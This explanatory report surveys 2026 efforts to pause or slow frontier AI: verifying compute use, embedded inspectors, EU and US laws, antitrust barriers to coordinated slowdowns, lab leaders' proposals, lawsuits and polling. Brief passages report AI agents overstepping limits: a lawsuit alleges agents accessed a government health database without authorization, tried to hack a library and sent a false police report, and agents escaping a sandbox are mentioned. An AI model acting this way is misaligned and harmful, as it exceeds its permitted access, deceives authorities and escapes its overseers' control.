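Checking that chips do only inference is simpler than verifying training. An auditor can rerun a random sample of a company's recorded work and see whether the answers match, or the company can prove mathematically, without revealing its customers' data, that it ran an approved model. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes both methods but warns against relying on them alone. Lui notes that verifying training, though technically harder, would allow some of it to continue. If only inference can be verified, the choice is between stopping all training in monitored facilities and trusting whoever does it.

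AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier AI companies, with access to buildings, messages, code and records of chip use. They could check compliance with limits that can't be verified by counting chips, such as a ban on autonomous AI research or on certain kinds of post-training. The method needs no new hardware, but it would expose nearly everything a company does to a rival government. OpenAI gave its embedded evaluators much less freedom than this in 2026, even though they didn't work for a foreign power. Inspectors in known labs would also need chip tracking to help find secret ones.

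The Institute for Progress, the think tank whose estimates of the American lead appear above, supports work on verification but isn't campaigning for a halt. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, its researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they aren't certain pacing would do more good than harm. They still want the government to develop verification technology, because officials couldn't pace AI in the way they prefer without preparing first. The institute also recommends using the new dialogue between Washington and Beijing to prepare verification measures.

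### The power that enforcement needs

If a system is strong enough to stop dangerous AI, governments could also use it to control people and protect favored companies. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement creates some authoritarian risk, but think the current path creates more. Their coalition's executive council would start with two members, the United States and China, and they deliberately let a small number of countries change the rules. That would help the council respond quickly to new risks, but most of the world would live under limits it had little part in setting.

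A related problem is that if inference-only chips run only approved models, a government could use its control over approvals to exclude models that answer questions it dislikes. Eichengreen and colleagues also say, like the Fudan University analysis, that a pause would shield existing developers from newcomers. They would want regulators to prevent those developers from exploiting their position.

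Others fear that the controls would reach their own computers. An Astral Codex Ten post suggested that people could modify phone and laptop chips to prevent them from training AI if they became worried about powerful training on small machines. A reader objected that he didn't want hardware that restricted what he could do with it. His concern is remote while frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips. It would become realistic if algorithms improved enough for such training to run on a single consumer graphics card, although Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably be infeasible by then.

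Barnett writes that enforcing a pause may also require governments to threaten military action against a project that ignores every other penalty. He expects that leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI development would carry out the threat, but threatening a nuclear power would be dangerous. A false alarm could start the kind of conflict the agreement was supposed to prevent.

Fist and colleagues try to limit these dangers by recommending only measures that target serious and irreversible harms, and by avoiding a new regulatory body that a few companies could capture. Timing also matters, because inspectors can now check frontier training by visiting a limited number of data centers, and their authority could be confined to those sites. If governments wait until the same training fits on 100 chips, they will have to search far more places and will need much more power over ordinary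 people to do it.

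## Who can order a halt by law, and what stands in the way?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general legal power to stop a company from training a frontier model. Lawmakers have mostly regulated release, because that is when a model reaches the public. A power to block release could keep the refund agent out of shops, but it could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for it. So it matters whether a law covers training, use inside the company, or only release.

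### What existing laws reach

Article 5 of the EU AI Act (2024) bans AI for certain purposes. The original text listed eight, including social scoring and building facial recognition databases from images scraped indiscriminately off the internet. The article prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of such systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A company can still train a model that could be used for these purposes, and general-purpose frontier models are not on the list.

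Article 93 lets the European Commission request that the developer of a general-purpose model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission has been able to enforce this power since August 2026. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has less authority over training. The Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service. Developers of the most powerful models must still assess risks that arise from development, and under the Commission's guidelines a model's life begins with its large pretraining run. Officials can therefore ask about a run, but the Act gives them no express power to stop it. One of the Act's recitals also excludes models that a company uses for purely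 internal processes, as long as its products don't depend on them and nobody's rights are affected.

European data protection law comes closer to giving authorities power over training. The General Data Protection Regulation lets them impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing" of personal data. In August 2024, after Ireland's regulator went to court, the social network X agreed to suspend its use of European users' posts to train its Grok model. X could still train Grok on other material.

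California's SB 53 (2025) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". But each company writes its own framework, so California can fine a company for failing to pause only if its framework promised a pause. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a promise in one need not appear in the other. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before they began training, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

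New York nearly adopted a stronger rule on release. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act under which a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that removed this ban and brought the bill closer to California's law. The law takes effect in January 2027.

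A 2025 Illinois law restricts the use of AI for therapy. Companies "may not provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. A chatbot company can comply without withdrawing its chatbot if it stops offering therapy.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of the development process but has no legal force. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

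| Measure | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Not covered | Banned purposes only | Banned purposes only |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Duties to assess risk, but no express power to stop | Largely outside | Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| California, SB 53 | Only what the company's framework promises | The same, plus a review before extensive use | The same, plus a published report |
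| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| Illinois, therapy law | Not covered | Not covered | Therapy without a licensed professional |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The US government has already interrupted access to released models through export controls, which made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks. Congress wrote those controls to keep technology from foreign rivals, so they are poorly suited to dealing with a model that is dangerous within the United States.

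A new law could also require testing without giving anyone the power to act on the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework that would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate every frontier model before release. The center could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, for instance because it had too few testers, the developer could release the model anyway.

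### When rivals agree to slow down

If no regulator can order a pause, companies could agree on one themselves, but competition law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". If the only five bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, customers pay more for it, and the bakers can't defend the agreement by arguing that bread is bad for people's health. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement, because rivals would be restricting output or slowing innovation.

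Courts have been unsympathetic to safety as an excuse for limiting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. In 1969, the Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the case was settled. An AI pause would have the opposite aim, to protect the public, but the carmakers' case shows why officials distrust rivals who coordinate the pace of technology.

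In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Nine days earlier, Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the idea within hours (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, 2026). By October, AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026).

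Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson was suspicious of companies that asked for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, arguing that the combination would protect them from newcomers (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

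Other officials think an exemption is unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, arguing that the law already permits legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any lab with a specific concern and mentioned a 2014 government statement that companies can usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, also saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google.

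These reassurances cover only part of what a pause would require. If OpenAI told Anthropic how its agents escaped a sandbox, that would resemble the information sharing that the 2014 statement allows. But an agreement between the two companies not to train a stronger model before June would limit what they produce, and according to the Mondaq article, the statement doesn't necessarily resolve whether such limits are allowed.

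Existing protections are incomplete too. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits of joint research projects, and companies that register with the government face reduced damages. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for a pacing agreement. The Justice Department can also review a plan in advance and state whether it intends to sue, but that would not stop subscribers from suing. Congress could stop them by passing an exemption, although it would not bind competition authorities in Europe.

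The matter was still unsettled in mid-November. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection, and the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. It would be simpler for the government to set the limits itself, because companies obeying the same law don't need an agreement with one another.

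### Two proposals from the labs

Amodei had already called for such a law in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, much as aviation authorities can ground unsafe aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he also argued that Trump's executive order on AI should make testing mandatory, which it did not.

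His November essay extends the idea to training. It outlines five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describes them in detail:

1. Companies would assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
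2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models, with a power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
4. Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
5. Once a model's capabilities passed set thresholds, the law would block its training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match.

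According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's own wait lasts only 14 days. If a lab produced a much stronger model every six months, the proposed wait would cover a third to half of each cycle, though the lab could keep using its previous model.

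Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed wait is too short. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he objects that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that case-by-case approval can work, because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would continue as before, but with official approval. By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, an entrepreneur quoted by Freedom Bunker, thinks Amodei has not considered who would restrain officials with the power to switch AI off.

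Altman and Brockman's proposal, published the same day, would also stop companies at capability thresholds until they had shown adequate safeguards. But it adds a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and that limit could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. They argue that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it. Amodei's fifth principle would let a model with good enough safeguards go ahead however intelligent it was, whereas OpenAI's limit could still stop it.

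OpenAI's plan is much less developed, however. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. The plan also doesn't specify what role governments would play. Eight days earlier, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common thresholds but gave no number or starting date, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. If labs adopted such limits by agreement, they would face the antitrust problem again.

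Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

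| Proposal | What would stop | Who would decide | What would let work continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's tests and thresholds | Training or deployment of a model whose safeguards lag | Government or licensed testers, under a federal law | Matching safety and security |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a much stronger model to build the next | Congress; an agency could extend it | 60 to 90 days |
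| OpenAI's limits | Progress past each threshold, and intelligence too far above human level | Not specified; "society" for the upper limit | Demonstrated safeguards; greater confidence and human ability |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced development | Congress and a new department | Comprehensive regulation, but never for superintelligence |

Some critics question whether Anthropic would support its own chief executive's plan. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of the proposals, says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft from October. The draft would have displaced some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can be stricter (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training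 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the new rules. Bullock expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong bills, and suggests testing this by drafting a bill based on Amodei's essay and asking the company to endorse it.

### Asking a court to stop development

Four nonprofit groups are seeking a halt in court instead of waiting for Congress. On November 12, 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They asked for an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

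They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws by arguing that breaking them is an unlawful practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups name five such practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger a whole community, such as storing explosives in a town. The nuisance claim relies on past incidents and future harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

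Beyond the Hugging Face incident, the groups allege in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that AI agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the defendants' warnings. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

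To sue under this law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023, California's Supreme Court let an organization meet that test by counting staff time it spent responding to a threat to its mission, which may help the nonprofits. A harder problem is that California judges can decline such cases if deciding them would require setting complex economic policy, as freezing the country's largest AI developers arguably would. The executives' warnings also don't prove that any particular next model would be a nuisance, because they only express beliefs about AI in general.

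The remedy has a defined scope and named targets, so it is more definite than "never build AI". It would cover five large American developers at once, so none of them could take over the others' work. But developers elsewhere could continue, and today's models would stay in use with their existing risks. A judge would also need a way to tell whether a new system was "more capable". OpenAI's perplexity measure might work better here than in an agreement between labs, because each company's new model would be compared only with its own earlier ones.

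The day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. State governments are seeking narrower orders against OpenAI. Florida asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states filed lawsuits in October over harm to ChatGPT's users. They want financial penalties and an order stopping OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

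AI companies therefore face one lawsuit for allegedly slowing down together and others for failing to stop. A company that pauses on its own, as OpenAI did in September, avoids the first kind of claim but bears the full commercial cost.

### Political support and opposition

President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI. InfoCom reports that he argues for milder rules, saying China could catch up. He can veto any federal bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

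The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will be more open to regulation. Democrats made large gains in the House and Senate in November, and Bloomberg reports that some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy. Hearings and bills are now more likely, but a law that could halt training would still need either the president's signature or many Republican votes to override a veto. States can act without the president's approval, unless Congress preempts their laws.

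Talks between Washington and Beijing have produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but no limit on AI development in either country. Amodei welcomed the hotline in a footnote, and it could help after an accident such as the Hugging Face breach. At the same time, he would keep restricting China's access to chips by blocking shipments and cutting off remote access to data centers.

Anthropic went public in November, giving investors a more direct interest in the pace of AI. Its shares rose the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, so shareholders may tolerate a short pause. An indefinite halt would threaten the growth they paid for, and Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks of a pacing agreement. Those duties are looser at Anthropic and OpenAI because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial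 interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

Polls have found broad support for slowing AI development, though the majority's size depends on the question. In April 2023, YouGov told Americans about the open letter signed by technology leaders, then asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". About 69% said yes. The research group Rethink Priorities asked a similar question that year but told people that experts disagreed. About 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it.

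In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. In a Future of Life Institute survey the same year, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that position, so its result warrants more caution than Gallup's.

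All four polls predate the incidents of 2026, which may have increased support. But people who support a pause in a survey may not vote on the issue, and none of the pollsters asked them to accept a specific sacrifice, such as lower retirement savings or a longer wait for a medical treatment.
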